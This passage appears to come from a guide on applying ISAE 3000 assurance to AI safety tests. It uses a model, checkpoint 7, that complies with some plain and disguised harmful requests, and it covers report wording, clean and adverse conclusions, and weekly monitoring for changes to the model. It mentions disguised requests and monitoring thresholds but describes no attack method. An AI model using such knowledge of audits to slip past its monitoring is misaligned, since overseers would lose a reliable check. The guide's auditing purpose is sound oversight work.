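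> We measured checkpoint 7 under the protocol we gave the insurer and the developer before the test. In our opinion, the following results accord with that protocol in all material respects. The model complied with 9 of 2,000 plain requests (0.45%) and 30 of 1,000 disguised requests (3.0%). With 95% confidence, the rate for plain requests is below the 1% limit and the rate for disguised requests is above it.

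As an example of limited assurance in a direct engagement, suppose the insurer wanted a quick answer about plain requests only. A program graded the 2,000 answers, and people read the 9 it marked as compliance and a random 200 of the others.

> Checkpoint 7 complied with 9 of the 2,000 plain requests we sent it. We obtained substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. Based on the work described in this report, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that this result departs materially from the protocol.

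The last draft does not mention the 1% limit, because even with 200 clean answers there could still be nearly 30 missed compliances, which would raise the rate to about 1.9%. The conclusion adds little to the count, and readers can judge it only from the description of the work. Under ISAE 3000, a limited assurance report should therefore describe the work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report would. The practitioner may also list omitted procedures that reasonable assurance would normally include.

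Each report also needs a warning that the parties designed the criteria for a particular purpose, so the result may not suit other uses. If a developer wants to put a badge on its website instead of the full report, ISAE 3000 requires the written report to be readily available with the badge, for instance through a link. The practitioner also can't write that the work was done "by reference to" the standard, because readers might assume full compliance.

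### A clean conclusion on a badly behaved model

If the developer had correctly published a count of 130, over its 1% limit, the practitioner in an attestation engagement could write:

> In our opinion, the developer's statement that checkpoint 7 complied with 130 of 10,000 requests (1.3%), and therefore exceeded the developer's 1% limit, is fair, in all material respects.

This conclusion is unmodified, or "clean", because the reported result matches the correct one. A conclusion can also be adverse when the model is well under the limit. For example, if the developer published a count of 10 and the correct count was 40, the error of 30 would exceed the materiality threshold of 20.

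When the claim is about compliance with the limit, the conclusion also depends on the terms of the engagement. Under paragraph 77 of ISAE 3000, a breach is still a material misstatement even if the developer describes it properly. The practitioner must then give a qualified or adverse conclusion about the model and the limit, unless the terms specifically require a conclusion on the developer's statement. In that case, the practitioner gives a clean conclusion and adds an Emphasis of Matter, a paragraph that draws attention to the breach.

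The practitioner should make the breach prominent in every case, since a developer could otherwise advertise "a clean opinion from an independent firm" without mentioning the 1.3%. ISAE 3000 also advises the practitioner to consider, before accepting the work, whether the client intends to use the practitioner's name inappropriately. In a direct engagement, the conclusion would include the practitioner's own count, so readers would see the bad result without a separate paragraph.

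### Events that end the conclusion's validity

Later events can make a conclusion about a product outdated in a day, while a conclusion about a past count can remain true indefinitely. The report on the running example should therefore state the hash of checkpoint 7, the test settings, and which later events would affect each part.

| Event after the report | Count of 40 | Rate for checkpoint 7 | Statement that customers receive checkpoint 7 |
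|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases checkpoint 8 | Stands | Stands, but for an older model | Ends for customers who move to checkpoint 8 |
| The developer changes the standing instructions or filters | Stands | Stands for the tested settings only | Stands, but the product may behave differently |
| Someone publishes a new way to disguise requests | Stands | Stands, because it covers plain requests only | Stands |
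| An unreported run from September comes to light | Needs review | Needs review | Stands |
| Someone finds that training used requests from the bank | Needs review for an omission | Needs review, because the rate may mislead | Stands |

Unlike the others, the last two events reveal facts that already existed when the practitioner signed. Under paragraph 61 of ISAE 3000, a practitioner who learns of such a fact must respond if it might have led them to amend the report, for example by discussing it with the developer. But they have no duty to keep testing after the date of the report, so they may never find out that the developer has released checkpoint 8.

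To find out when a conclusion should lapse, Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks on things that change faster. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year and new releases as they happen, while automatic monitoring would watch the model's behaviour continuously. An ordinary ISAE 3000 report includes none of this, so the parties would have to agree on it separately. At a minimum, the developer should commit to telling users about changes to the weights, standing instructions or filters.

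A practitioner who agrees to monitor the product could send the same 200 borderline requests through a customer account each week and compare the answers with those of checkpoint 7. The threshold for flagging a change needs to be strict, because a 5% chance of a false alarm each week means a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Lowering the weekly chance to 0.1% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but makes small changes harder to detect.

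Brundage and colleagues also point out that the field has no consensus on how large a change in a model's abilities should require a new review. The practitioner therefore has to set the rule in the report. For the running example, it could read:

> Our conclusion on the rate applies only to the weights and settings identified in this report. It does not cover the developer's product after any change to the weights, standing instructions or filters, or after our weekly comparison finds a difference that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 weeks.
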